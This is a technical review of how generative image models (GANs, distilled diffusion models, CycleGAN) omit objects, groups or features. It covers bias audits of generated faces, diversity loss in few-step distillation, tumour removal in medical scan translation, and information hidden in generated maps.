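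In *Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods* (2023), Ravuri, Rey and colleagues tested how well two related measures, recall and coverage, detect missing classes. They simulated generators with known omissions by removing up to eight of the ten classes from the CIFAR-10 training set, then compared the remaining photographs with the complete test set. Recall greatly overestimated how well the missing classes were represented. Coverage did better but also gave overestimates when several classes were absent.

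Recall also depends on what the feature network responds to. If the network assigns almost the same features to a church with or without a distant visitor, a generated church with no visitor will count as a match for a photograph that has one. Recall can then stay high even if the generator leaves out every such figure. Similarly, a segmentation network can't count objects it has no label for. An auditor who relies on one fixed network may therefore miss the same features that the discriminator missed.

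### A better test for missing classes

Ravuri and colleagues proposed a test that gives each real image a weight and asks how far the weights have to change for the real collection to resemble the generated one. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the real images, $\phi(x_i)$ the features of image $i$, and $\pi_i$ its weight. The simplest version solves

$$\min_{\pi}\sum_i \pi_i\log(n\pi_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\pi_i\,\phi(x_i)=\mathbb E_{\text{generated}}[\phi],\quad \sum_i\pi_i=1,\quad \pi_i\ge 0$$

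The optimisation minimises the KL divergence between the new weights and equal weights, subject to the constraint that the weighted real images have the same average features as the generated ones.

Suppose the features are (1, 0) for an empty church and (0, 1) for a church with people, and people appear in 30% of the photographs. If the generator produces only empty churches, its average is (1, 0), so every photograph with people must receive a weight of zero. If 10% of its images contain people, the photographs with people share a total weight of 0.1, and each gets a third of its original weight. Low weights therefore identify individual photographs that the generator omits or represents too rarely.

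On the CIFAR-10 "generators", the test picked out the missing classes more accurately than recall or coverage did. A stronger version, which compares more than the average features, had the lowest error when Ravuri and colleagues made five classes more or less common than the other five. The next best measure's error was 29% to 212% larger. The simple test worked about as well with features from a second network, which is reassuring for detecting whole missing classes such as ships and frogs. It might still fail to detect a missing small object, because that object might have little effect on either network's features.

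Ravuri and colleagues then took two models trained on ImageNet and applied a version that also weights the generated images. One model was BigGAN-deep, a large GAN that takes the class as an input. Among images of monarch butterflies, it was worst at representing swarms and butterflies that fill much of the picture. A standard audit by class would have missed this, because the model does generate monarch butterflies.

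The other model, a cascaded diffusion model with no discriminator, also did worst on swarms. Swarms may be hard to generate or rare in the data. This comparison covers only one class of image, but it is a reason not to attribute every omission in a GAN to its discriminator.

### Do GANs make minorities rarer?

Auditors can also measure omissions in generated faces by comparing the share of women or of a racial group in the training photographs with the share in the generated ones. They first need to check whether the generator changed that share, because a generator that perfectly copies an unbalanced collection will also produce few members of a minority.

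In *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) collected 17,245 photographs of engineering professors at American universities and trained several GANs on them. They asked people to classify small samples of real and generated faces. Women made up 20% of the real sample but only 6.67% of the faces from DCGAN. The share of non-white faces fell from 24% to 1.33% with DCGAN and to 11.33% with Progressive GAN. Progressive GAN did not significantly reduce the share of women in this test.

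These percentages imply about 50 real and 150 generated faces for each comparison, so the 1.33% amounts to two faces. A second test ran Microsoft's commercial face classifier on 5,000 images per set. The classifier labelled 16.5% of the real faces as female, compared with 14.8% of those from Progressive GAN, 11.8% from DCGAN and 3.9% from AdaGAN. DCGAN still made women rarer in this larger sample, but by much less than the small one suggested.

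The published significance levels for Progressive GAN do not match the percentages and sample sizes, which give p-values of about 0.014 for the drop in non-white faces (published as 0.001) and about 0.01 for the drop in women (published as 0.09). Both drops are probably real, though neither is as certain as the result for DCGAN.

AdaGAN both omitted women and distorted faces. The classifier could not determine the sex of 11.8% of its faces, compared with 3.1% of the real ones. Even if all the additional unclear faces were badly drawn women, they would explain only 8.7 of the 12.6 percentage points by which the female share fell. With DCGAN, the human raters also agreed less often about which faces were female or non-white, so the groups that became rarer were also drawn less clearly. This fits the theory that a generator omits what it draws badly, but it could equally mean that the generator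 draws a group badly because it rarely generates that group during training.

Jain and colleagues also trained CycleGAN, which translates between two collections of images without matched pairs, to turn celebrities' faces into those of engineering professors. In the examples they show, it lightened the skin of non-white celebrities and made women's faces more masculine. Here the discriminator may well have checked sex and skin colour. Most of the professors were white men, so lighter skin or more masculine features make a face look more typical of the target collection.

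Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, reached a different conclusion about proportions. They trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 adapted to smaller datasets, on three sets of 12,000 faces that were 20%, 50% and 80% Black, with the rest white. They also examined a model trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 faces used in much of this research. Annotators judged about 4% of a sample of FFHQ to be Black and 69% white.

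In all four cases, the share in the training data fell within the 95% confidence interval for the generated faces, so the generators reproduced the imbalance without measurably worsening it. For the smallest group, however, the test could have missed a fall from 4% to 3%, because the margin of error for a 4% share of 1,000 images is about 1.2 percentage points. Annotators also disagreed with the original race labels on 24% of a sample of real faces, although they were more consistent when separating Black from white faces.

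The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the larger test by Jain and colleagues, Progressive GAN lost far fewer women than the older DCGAN, and StyleGAN2-ADA is newer than both. StyleGAN also came closest to the real object counts in bedrooms. Better GANs seem to preserve common groups more faithfully, so adversarial training doesn't inevitably cause a serious loss of minority faces. Neither study varied the discriminator while keeping the generator fixed, so they can't show which network caused the difference.

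### Omissions added by truncation

Users often change a generator's output after training in a way that makes minorities much rarer. StyleGAN first converts its random numbers into an intermediate vector $w$. Truncation moves that vector towards the average vector $\bar w$ before the generator draws the image:

$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w)$$

At $\psi=1$ truncation has no effect, and at $\psi=0$ every image is the same average face. Values in between usually give better-looking images because they avoid unusual inputs. Raters in the study by Maluleke and colleagues preferred images made with $\psi=0.5$ to untruncated ones 58.7% of the time.

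In the annotated sample from the FFHQ model, the same truncation setting reduced the share of Black faces from 4% to 0%. Truncation also favoured the majority when the majority was Black, since stronger truncation increased the share of Black faces generated by the model trained on the 80% Black set.

In a simplified model, truncation can nearly eliminate a small group while a larger minority remains visible. Suppose that a generator draws a certain group whenever one normally distributed coordinate of $w$ is at least 1.75 standard deviations above its average, which happens 4% of the time. Truncation with $\psi=0.5$ halves the coordinate's distance from the average, so the original coordinate has to be 3.5 standard deviations above it, which happens only about once in 4,300 images. A group with a 20% share would fall to 4.6%. Real generators don't represent race in a single coordinate, so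 these figures are only illustrative.

Ravuri and colleagues found the same loss of variety in BigGAN-deep. Their test gave zero weight to 14 real images without truncation and to 3,420 at 0.2, the strongest setting they tried. The discriminator does not cause this omission, because truncation is applied after training and the generator can still produce the missing images without it. An audit of generated faces therefore needs to state the truncation setting before anyone can attribute a missing group to training.

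### Scoring faces with the discriminator

Grissom and colleagues examined the discriminator directly, which most audits do not. They used NVIDIA's trained StyleGAN3 discriminator to score the FFHQ photographs. Of the 100 highest-scoring faces, 74% were white and none were labelled Black, while Black faces were the largest group among the 100 lowest. Brighter images scored higher, but brightness did not fully explain the racial difference. In a separate collection of 1,043 labelled faces, white men with short hair scored highest and Black men with long hair scored lowest.

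These scores clearly depend on features related to skin colour, so this discriminator does check skin colour. Grissom and colleagues argue that a biased discriminator will also make the generator biased. That claim is less certain, because they did not count the faces the generator produced.

According to the formula for the optimal discriminator, real photographs of Black people would get higher scores if StyleGAN3 were leaving out Black faces, because the generator would rarely produce similar images. Their low scores could instead mean that the generator produces too many dark images, or that the discriminator is far from optimal and relies on brightness as a shortcut.

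The same reasoning offers another explanation for a result that Grissom and colleagues regard as pathological. Many of the highest-scoring photographs showed people with pink hair, which is rare in FFHQ. If the generator draws pink hair even less often than it appears in FFHQ, a good discriminator should give photographs of pink-haired people high scores. One could test this by counting pink-haired faces in the generator's output.

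### Audits from 2025 and 2026

*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) used a generator trained on FFHQ and assumed that its faces had the same distribution as the training set. The sexes were well balanced, but the racial groups were not, so the researchers selected faces to match the 2020 United States census. Selection corrects the shares of groups that the generator produces, but it can't restore a missing group or correct omissions within a group.

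*Fairness is in the details* (2025) found such a difference within groups. In a set of GAN faces, women were 1.37 times as likely as men to have the lightest skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical classification. The second-lightest type appeared in 66% of women and 52% of men. An auditor who counted gender and skin type separately would have missed this association. The figures don't show whether the GAN created it or copied it from its training photographs.

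*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) audited neutral faces from eight text-to-image models, including Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Qwen. Four models generated far too many men, two generated more than 80% women, and two were fairly balanced. All eight favoured people aged 20 to 39, who made up more than 80% of the faces in six models, while children and people over 60 were severely underrepresented. These gaps are large relative to the world's population, but photographs collected from the internet may have similar ones. To measure what training itself removed, an auditor would have to count the same groups in each model's training images.

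## Audits of few-step image generators that use adversarial losses

Many text-to-image models come in two versions, a slow diffusion model and a fast model distilled from it. Developers often train the fast version with a discriminator. When its images vary less than the slow version's, measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggest a cause other than the discriminator. Models distilled without a discriminator also lose much of their variety, and adding one sometimes restores part of it.

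### How a slow model becomes a fast one

A diffusion model typically takes 20 to 100 steps to turn noise into an image. If the prompt stays the same and the steps add no further randomness, two images differ only because they started from different noise.

Distillation trains a fast student to replace the slow teacher. One approach teaches the student to reach the same image as the teacher from the same noise, which is hard to do well in very few steps. Distribution matching distillation (DMD) requires only that the student's images as a whole resemble the teacher's. One round of training works as follows:

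1. The student turns random noise into an image in one to four steps.
2. The training program adds fresh noise to that image.
3. The teacher estimates which change would make the noisy image more typical of its own output. A second network, trained on the student's recent images, does the same for the student's output.
4. The student's parameters move so that its image becomes more typical of the teacher and less typical of the student.
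5. The second network trains on new images from the student.

Leaving out a weighting factor, the gradient for the student $G$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(s_{\text{student}}(x_t)-s_{\text{teacher}}(x_t)\big)\,\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy image and each $s$ is the slope of the log frequency of such images. There is no discriminator in this procedure. The loss is a reverse KL divergence, which penalises a smeared figure far more than a missing one.

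The formula also shows why a missing kind of image tends to stay missing. Suppose 70% of the teacher's churches are empty, and the student makes only empty ones, in the same relative proportions as the teacher. The student's frequency for each is then the teacher's divided by 0.7. The logarithms of the two frequencies differ by a constant, so their slopes are equal and the update is zero.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Data-Forcing Distillation* that a dropped mode gives no gradient, which is a little too strong because the added noise makes separate modes overlap. In the earlier example, the data has clusters at 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the student covers only the one at 0. Without added noise, the difference in slopes at 0 is about $2\times10^{-13}$. With enough noise to raise both standard deviations to 2, it is 0.12. The student can therefore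 get a gradient towards the missing cluster, but almost all of it comes from very noisy images.

### Where a discriminator enters

Developers have added discriminators to distillation in several ways, and the choice of comparison images determines what the discriminator can check.

| Method | Example | What the discriminator compares with the student's output |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial diffusion distillation | SDXL-Turbo | Real images |
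| Progressive adversarial distillation | SDXL-Lightning | The teacher's partly denoised images |
| DMD2, the successor to DMD | SDXL-DMD2 | Real images |
| Adversarial post-training | One-step video generators | Real videos |
| Adversarial self-distillation | A video model based on Wan2.1 | The same student's output with one more step |

Adversarial diffusion distillation combines the discriminator's score with guidance from the teacher. Adversarial post-training starts from a trained diffusion model and trains its one-step output directly against real videos. DMD2 keeps the DMD loss and adds a discriminator. Chen and colleagues say the discriminator is meant to counter mode dropping and bring real data into training.

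*Towards One-Step Causal Video Generation via Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposed the last method in the table. Its discriminator uses a relativistic pairing loss to compare videos that the student makes in $n$ steps with videos the student makes in $n+1$ steps. This gives the student an easier target than the teacher's output. But if the student leaves people out at both step counts, their absence doesn't help the discriminator tell the two sets apart. Only the DMD loss, which the method also uses, could then push the student to put people back.

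### Variety lost in the first step

David Bau, who led the audit that found people missing from generated churches, later studied distilled models with Rohit Gandikota in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2026). They generated 100 images per prompt from different starting noise and averaged the DreamSim distance, which measures how different two images look, between pairs. They also tested a hybrid in which the slow original model takes the first step and the fast distilled model takes the rest.

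| Slow and fast model | Slow | Fast | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL and SDXL-DMD2, five prompts | 0.337 | 0.264 | 0.350 |
| SD 2.1 and SD-Turbo, one prompt | 0.298 | 0.171 | 0.294 |
| PixArt-Alpha and PixArt-Delta, one prompt | 0.342 | 0.198 | 0.339 |

SDXL-DMD2 lost 22% of SDXL's variety, and SD-Turbo and PixArt-Delta lost about 42% each. SD-Turbo was trained with a discriminator, while PixArt-Delta was trained with consistency distillation, which teaches the student to give the same final image from any point along the teacher's path and needs no discriminator. Their similar drops in variety suggest that the discriminator isn't the main cause, but the evidence is weak because each pair of models was tested on only one prompt.

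To find when variety disappears, Gandikota and Bau looked at the final image that each model predicts after every step. Fast models settled most of the layout in their first step, whereas slow ones needed about 30% of their steps to get as far. As a control, the supplement to *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the reverse swap, in which the fast model takes the first step and SDXL finishes the image. The distance was then only 0.251. The supplement labels the control's figures as results for one prompt, but two of them match the five-prompt averages, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

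The fast models could still produce varied images. Gandikota and Bau trained small add-ons on SDXL that change an image along the directions in which SDXL's images vary most. The same add-ons worked on four fast models without retraining. For the strongest direction, the add-on changed a text-matching score by 29.3% on SDXL and by 22.4% to 28.1% on the fast models. The missing variety must therefore come at least partly from how the fast models use their starting noise.

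The supplement offers a theory in which the discriminator plays no role. A student trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the teacher's possible outputs and loses the variation around it. The effect on the predicted image is multiplied by $(1-\bar\alpha)/\bar\alpha$, where $\bar\alpha$ is the share of the noisy image's variance that comes from the picture. The factor is 99 when this share is 1% and 1 when it is 50%, so the first step, where the image is noisiest, matters most. However, the average of many layouts is a blur, and these students produce sharp images, so some other part of the training must favour particular layouts. That could be a discriminator or the DMD loss. The theory also requires a teacher whose output varies randomly for a given input, but DMD's teacher is deterministic.

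### The same distillation with and without a discriminator

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis*, ran the most useful comparison for separating the causes. They distilled two models with DMD alone and again with a discriminator added, keeping the training data, amount of training and number of steps the same. For each prompt they generated nine images and subtracted the average similarity between pairs from 1. They measured similarity with two networks: DINO, which responds more to structure, and CLIP, which responds more to what the image depicts. On prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of user requests, the results were:

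| Model | SD3.5-Medium: DINO | SD3.5-Medium: CLIP | SDXL: DINO | SDXL: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow teacher | 0.240 | 0.221 | 0.219 | 0.204 |
| DMD alone | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.109 | 0.133 |
| DMD with a discriminator | 0.183 | 0.162 | 0.126 | 0.124 |
| DP-DMD, no discriminator | 0.179 | 0.182 | 0.173 | 0.161 |

DMD alone, which uses no discriminator, removed 43% of the structural variety from SD3.5-Medium and 50% from SDXL. Adding a discriminator recovered 45% of the lost variety on SD3.5-Medium but only about 15% on SDXL.

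On SDXL, when Wu and colleagues added the discriminator, CLIP diversity fell from 0.133 to 0.124, and on captions from COCO, a set of everyday photographs, it fell from 0.143 to 0.117. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a discriminator can reduce variety. The discriminator may have made layouts more varied while narrowing what the images depicted. The gain on SD3.5-Medium also calls for some caution, because both measures of image quality fell, and Wu and colleagues warn that artefacts can inflate diversity scores computed from a network's features.

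*DistillAlign* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a video teacher's output the student still covers, which same-prompt variety doesn't show. Using 256 videos from each model, it calculated coverage, the share of spheres around the teacher's videos that contain at least one student video. Coverage works like recall, but because the spheres are centered on the teacher's videos, an odd student video can't enlarge them.

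Coverage fell in all four set-ups during distribution matching distillation (DMD) without an adversarial loss term. In the set-up that started highest, it fell from 0.648 to 0.527. In one run, a video quality score peaked after 1,000 updates and then declined, while variety fell throughout, so stopping at that peak would have given videos that scored higher and varied more.

In *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that Drifting and W-Flow, two recent one-step generators trained without a discriminator, also respond weakly to noise when a separate style input is held fixed.

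### Repairing the first step

Wu and colleagues' own method, DP-DMD, trains the student's first step separately. By default, that step learns to match the direction from the starting noise to the state the teacher reaches after five steps. The later steps use the DMD loss, and the method stops that loss from changing the first step. On SDXL, DP-DMD recovered more variety than adding a discriminator did.

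*A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the importance of the first step on newer models. Replacing the first of four steps in a distilled SD3-Medium with the teacher's raised DINO diversity from 0.214 to 0.312, with gains on 98 of 100 prompts. Replacing only that step gave 91% of the largest gain from replacing more steps.

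They then built ReSeed, a repair that does not need the teacher after training. It adds a fixed set of numbers to the student's internal signals during the first step and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Model | Slow teacher | Student | Student with ReSeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3-Medium | 0.269 | 0.214 | 0.294 |
| SD3.5-Medium | 0.283 | 0.236 | 0.328 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.242 | 0.158 | 0.234 |
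| Wan2.1 video | 0.501 | 0.337 | 0.429 |

For SD3-Medium, ReSeed has 72,192 parameters, less than 0.004% of the student's total, and uses the same values for every prompt and noise sample. It therefore can't be storing the missing images. The student must already have been able to generate them, so lack of capacity explains little of why they were missing.

These scores overstate the repair by making two repaired students appear more varied than their teachers. Gandikota and Bau's hybrid also appeared more varied than its teacher. A likely reason is guidance, a setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely but usually makes them less varied. Tang and colleagues ran the two teachers with strong guidance and the students without any. When they raised the teacher's guidance from 1 to 10 while training ReSeed, the repaired student's diversity fell from 0.313 to 0.287. Gandikota and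 Bau's hybrid also worked best with almost no guidance in the first step. Guidance may therefore explain part of what these studies attribute to distillation.

On Wan2.1, the repair also lowered the score for movement from 0.531 to 0.329 and the score for image quality from 0.698 to 0.675.

The size of the original diversity loss depends heavily on the test. SD3.5-Medium lost 43% of its DINO diversity on user requests and 27% on COCO captions in Wu and colleagues' tests, and 17% in Tang and colleagues' test. The two groups trained their own students, so none of these percentages is a fixed property of DMD.

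Chen and colleagues removed the discriminator from DMD2. To pull the student towards modes it has missed, they have the teacher assess a video from a collection, instead of the student's own video, in about half the updates. They report that this restores diversity. Tang and colleagues tested the released model and found almost no change in DINO diversity, 0.336 against 0.337 for DMD2, though CLIP diversity rose from 0.127 to 0.135. A larger version of Wan2.1 generated the collection, which Chen and colleagues call real data, so anything that larger model omits would also be missing from the correction.

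*STRIDE* (Yadav, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to increase variety in the images from two models trained with adversarial distillation, FLUX.1-schnell and SD3.5 Turbo. The method adds noise to a model's internal features, but only along directions in which those features already vary. The average CLIP similarity between images from the same prompt fell from 0.738 to 0.683 on FLUX.1-schnell and from 0.771 to 0.725 on SD3.5 Turbo. These results show that both models could produce more varied images, but we can't tell how much variety distillation had removed without a comparison to the slower, undistilled versions.

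### Missing objects and attributes

Most of these studies measure how much images differ but don't identify which attributes are missing. The sample images give some idea. For the prompt "image of a car", SDXL produced cars of many types and colours in different places, while its DMD student produced similar red sports cars. SD-Turbo mostly produced silver or white cars on city streets. But nobody counted the colours, and the published examples may not be typical.

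Wu and colleagues provide the only object-level scores, using GenEval, which tests whether images contain what the prompt asks for. DP-DMD, a student model trained without a discriminator, scored 0.81 on prompts with two objects, against 0.78 for its teacher. It did slightly worse than the teacher on the number of objects (0.60 against 0.64) and on giving each object the right colour (0.48 against 0.53). They did not report GenEval scores for the student trained with a discriminator.

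An undistilled model can also drop a requested object. Gandikota and Bau asked the undistilled SDXL for a dog and a cat on a sofa and got only a dog. The predicted image at an intermediate step contained a cat's face, but later steps removed it. This is a single example, but neither a discriminator nor a shortage of steps can explain it.

GenEval checks only for objects named in the prompt, so it would not detect the kind of omission that Bau and colleagues found in GAN-generated images of churches. A few-step model could draw people whenever a user asks for them and still leave them out of every street scene whose prompt doesn't mention them. To test for this, one could give the same prompts to a teacher, a DMD student and a DMD student trained with a discriminator, then run a segmentation network on their images and count the objects that the prompts don't mention.

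## Reports from applied systems: medical images, maps, segmentation and 3D heads

A user probably won't notice if a few-step model leaves an unrequested pedestrian out of a street scene, but a doctor may miss the disease if a system that converts one kind of brain scan into another leaves out a tumour. Applied systems also provide useful evidence about omissions, because the input often shows what the output should contain. In several of these systems, researchers have traced a missing or misplaced feature to something specific that the discriminator didn't check.

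### Tumours that disappear in translation

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks to turn FLAIR scans of the brain into T1 scans. Both are types of MRI scan that show the same tissue with different contrast. The experiment used 1,700 slices from a public set of synthetic scans, half of them with tumours. Cohen and colleagues set aside 300 slices for testing and varied the share of T1 training slices that showed a tumour from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

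They did this for three losses, which gave 33 models. CycleGAN trained on unmatched scans, so half of its FLAIR slices could have tumours regardless of the share among its T1 slices. The other two kinds of model trained on matched pairs, so the two shares had to be equal. One was a conditional GAN whose discriminator received the FLAIR scan along with its translation, and the other used only an L1 loss, with no discriminator. A separate classifier then labelled the translations of the 300 test slices as healthy or tumorous.

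As the share of tumorous slices in the T1 training set rose, the classifier labelled a larger share of CycleGAN's translations as tumorous. The generator removed tumours when that set contained only healthy slices, and added them to healthy brains when it contained only tumorous ones.

CycleGAN's discriminator receives a T1 scan without the FLAIR scan it came from, so it can learn how often tumours should appear, but not which patients should have one. Suppose 20% of the T1 training slices show tumours, but half of the generator's translations do because it faithfully keeps the tumours in its FLAIR inputs. An optimal discriminator gives a translation with a tumour a score of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29, and gives a healthy one a score of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62. The generator's $-\log D$ loss is then 1.25 for a slice with a tumour and 0.49 for a healthy slice. It can lower this loss by removing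 60% of the tumours, so that only 20% of its translations show one. If 80% of the T1 slices show tumours, the same calculation favours adding tumours to 60% of the healthy slices.

So the discriminator does check for tumours here, and the generator may be able to draw them. If the two training sets had equal shares of scans with tumours, training would no longer push the generator to change that share, but the discriminator still couldn't check whether each translated scan matched its patient. The generator could remove one patient's tumour and add one to another patient's scan without changing the share.

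The L1 model was affected less because its loss doesn't depend on how common tumours are in the output as a whole. The loss is lowest when each pixel takes the median of the T1 values that occur with the given FLAIR input. If the FLAIR scan clearly shows a tumour, that median is a tumour's value whether tumours appear in 10% or 90% of the training slices. The L1 model failed on tumours only when its training set had none. It could translate healthy slices even after training only on slices with tumours, since those slices also contain healthy tissue.

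The conditional GAN fell between the two. Its labels were more stable than CycleGAN's, as expected, because its discriminator can compare each translation with its source. But its pixel errors still changed with the share of tumours in the training data. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a discriminator may use less of its capacity for features that are rare in its training images, but they did not test this by varying the discriminator's size.

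The exact size of these effects is uncertain because the classifier was right on only 80% of the test slices. If it made errors equally often on slices with and without tumours, it would label a fifth of the translations as tumorous even after the generator had removed every tumour. It also missed gradual changes. In some examples that it labelled correctly for all 33 models, the tumour visibly shrank when tumours were rare in the training data and grew when they were common.

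Cohen and colleagues chose extreme proportions, but real datasets are unbalanced too. *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks* (Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues, 2022) reviews 164 studies that used adversarial training in cancer imaging. It lists the small size of lesions and the imbalance between healthy and diseased subjects among the field's particular difficulties.

Sallé, Andrade-Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self-training*, found a milder fault in scans of real patients. They used CycleGAN to turn contrast-enhanced T1 scans into high-resolution T2 scans to train a network to outline vestibular schwannomas, benign tumours on a nerve near the inner ear. The translated scans looked right overall, but the tumours had altered features and stood out less from the surrounding tissue than in real T2 scans.

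Three CycleGANs trained with identical settings also produced different versions of the same tumour, so at least some of the change must have come from chance in training. Cohen and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so small differences between their models could also be due to chance. Sallé and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to set the proportion of tumours in training without knowing what mix of scans the system will later receive.

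To address this, they altered CycleGAN's output and left the model itself unchanged. The original scans came with labels marking each tumour, which let them brighten or darken that area in the translation. They then used SinGAN, a generator that learns from a single image, to blend the altered tumour into its surroundings. A segmentation network trained on these images, labelled the real T2 scans, and trained again on both sets. Results stopped improving after about three rounds. The method ranked first for tumour segmentation in the CrossMoDA 2022 challenge. It would be of little help to a doctor reading a translated scan, because someone would first have to mark the tumour in the original.

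### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN has a second loss that ought to protect tumours. Another generator translates each output back, and the loss measures how far the result is from the original. For a CycleGAN that turns an aerial photograph $x$ into a map, this term is

$$\big\|\,G_{\text{photo}}\big(G_{\text{map}}(x)\big)-x\,\big\|$$

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that in practice the second generator could restore a feature even when the map left it out, so the loss did not rise as expected.

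Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One new photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the dots reappeared in the right places when the second generator turned the map back into a photograph. The researchers observed the same effect with nearly every aerial photograph, and with CycleGANs trained on other kinds of images.

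When they amplified the contrast of the generated map, areas that had looked blank turned out to contain a fine pattern, which a real map did not have. They then tested how much the second generator relied on this pattern:

- Random noise with a standard deviation of only three brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as stronger noise did.
- Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards faint detail, destroyed the reconstruction.
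- Smooth noise, which varies slowly across the map, had little effect.

The second generator was evidently getting most of its information from the faint pattern and little from the visible map.

In another test, Chu and colleagues edited a tree into a grass field at two spots, one at a time, and recorded how each tree changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstructed photograph contained both trees, so the pattern can carry several features at once. But it isn't a general code for trees, because adding one of the changes to a map of a different place did not always produce a tree.

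CycleGAN's training strongly rewards storing information this way. Photographs that differ in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree can correspond to the same map, so a map that shows only what real maps show doesn't contain enough information to keep the reconstruction loss low. The map also has room for the extra information. A colour map of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 brightness values, and using one bit of each would store about 24 kilobytes, enough for a decent compressed copy of the photograph.

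The discriminator for maps could in principle have detected the pattern, since real maps lack it. But the pattern is faint, and Schwarz and colleagues' experiments suggest that discriminators are poor at detecting faint detail. The map generator could therefore keep both losses low by producing a map that looked real but contained a pattern the discriminator didn't penalise.

Leaving the dots off the map is correct, because real maps don't show them. But the reconstruction loss may stay low even if the generator also leaves out something that belongs there, such as a path. Chu and colleagues did not count such errors. The same might happen with medical scans, where a healthy-looking translation could carry a faint signal that lets the second generator restore the tumour. Cohen and colleagues mention that CycleGAN can encode information this way, but did not look for it in their scans. One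 could test for it by adding slight noise to the translated scan and checking whether the tumour disappears from the reconstruction.

Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels to hold the extra information. This would make the hidden pattern unnecessary and the system harder to attack, but it wouldn't put anything back into the visible map. They also suggested preventing the generator from hiding information at all. *Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, 2023) reports the same hidden signal in generated microscope images of cell nuclei, and notes that Porav and colleagues had proposed removing it with a denoising network. *StegoGAN* (Wu, 2024) uses the hidden signal to avoid adding realistic but false details when one collection contains classes that the other lacks.

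If a denoising network removes the signal, the reconstruction loss should again rise when the visible image lacks a feature. This may not be enough to preserve tumours if the target set has none, because the discriminator penalises every tumour that the generator keeps, while the reconstruction loss penalises every one that it removes. The outcome depends on how heavily the developers weight the two losses.

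### A generator that chooses what to paste

In Arandjelović and Zisserman (2019), in *Object Discovery with a Copy-Pasting GAN*, the generator could satisfy the discriminator by leaving out the one object it was supposed to find. They designed the system to locate objects without any labels. The generator receives a source image $I_s$ and draws a mask $m$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The program then pastes the selected part into a destination image $I_d$:

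$$I_c = m\odot I_s+(1-m)\odot I_d$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The discriminator judges whether the composite $I_c$ is a real image. If the mask cuts through an object or includes some of its background, the composite will look wrong, so the generator should do best by selecting whole objects.

An empty mask leaves the destination image unchanged, and a full mask reproduces the source. Both results are real images, so the discriminator cannot identify them as fake. Arandjelović and Zisserman report that without countermeasures, the generator always learned one of these shortcuts. Penalising empty or full masks would not prevent this, because the generator could use a very faint mask or select only a few scattered pixels.

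Their main safeguard tests whether the same mask works equally well on an unrelated image $I_u$. If $I_v = m\odot I_u+(1-m)\odot I_d$ is the second composite, the generator minimises

$$\log\big(1-D(I_c)\big)-\log\big(1-D(I_v)\big)$$

With an empty mask, both composites are the destination image, so the two terms cancel and the loss is zero. With a full mask, both are complete real images, and the terms cancel on average. With a good mask, the discriminator might score the first composite 0.5 and the second, which contains an object-shaped piece of some other scene, 0.1. The loss is about −0.59, so selecting the object gives a lower loss than either shortcut.

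Training then produced a subtler shortcut, in which the mask copied nearly the whole source image but left small gaps along its prominent edges. The gaps were hard to see in the first composite because they followed existing edges. They stood out in the unrelated image, so the second composite looked fake and the loss stayed low. Arandjelović and Zisserman blocked this by setting the border of every mask to zero. Copying everything then leaves a strip of the destination around the edge, which the discriminator can easily detect.

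They added other measures to help the discriminator learn. If the generator pastes nothing early in training, all the discriminator's "fake" examples are real images, and it can't learn anything useful from them. So they also trained it on composites made by pasting regions cut out with random polygons. They blurred its input to make it harder for it to rely on faint seams. They also trained it to predict the mask, which gives it information about where a composite is wrong. A patch discriminator can't provide this information, because most patches in a composite come entirely from one real image.

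Arandjelović and Zisserman tested these measures on pictures of coloured squares over small photographs and on rendered scenes of simple solids. They ran each version ten times. The score is the percentage of test images in which the mask matched one or more objects, measured at the best point in training. A run counted as stable if its final score was at least a tenth of its best.

| Safeguards | Squares: score | Squares: stable runs | Solids: score | Solids: stable runs |
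|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Unrelated image | 1.6 | 0 | 13.9 | 0 |
| Empty border | 51.4 | 0 | 64.9 | 6 |
| Both | 95.6 | 10 | 97.6 | 3 |
| Both, with blurring | 92.7 | 10 | 98.2 | 6 |
| Both, with random composites | 98.0 | 10 | 96.8 | 2 |
| Both, with mask prediction | 95.8 | 10 | 98.3 | 6 |
| All five | 97.0 | 10 | 93.2 | 8 |

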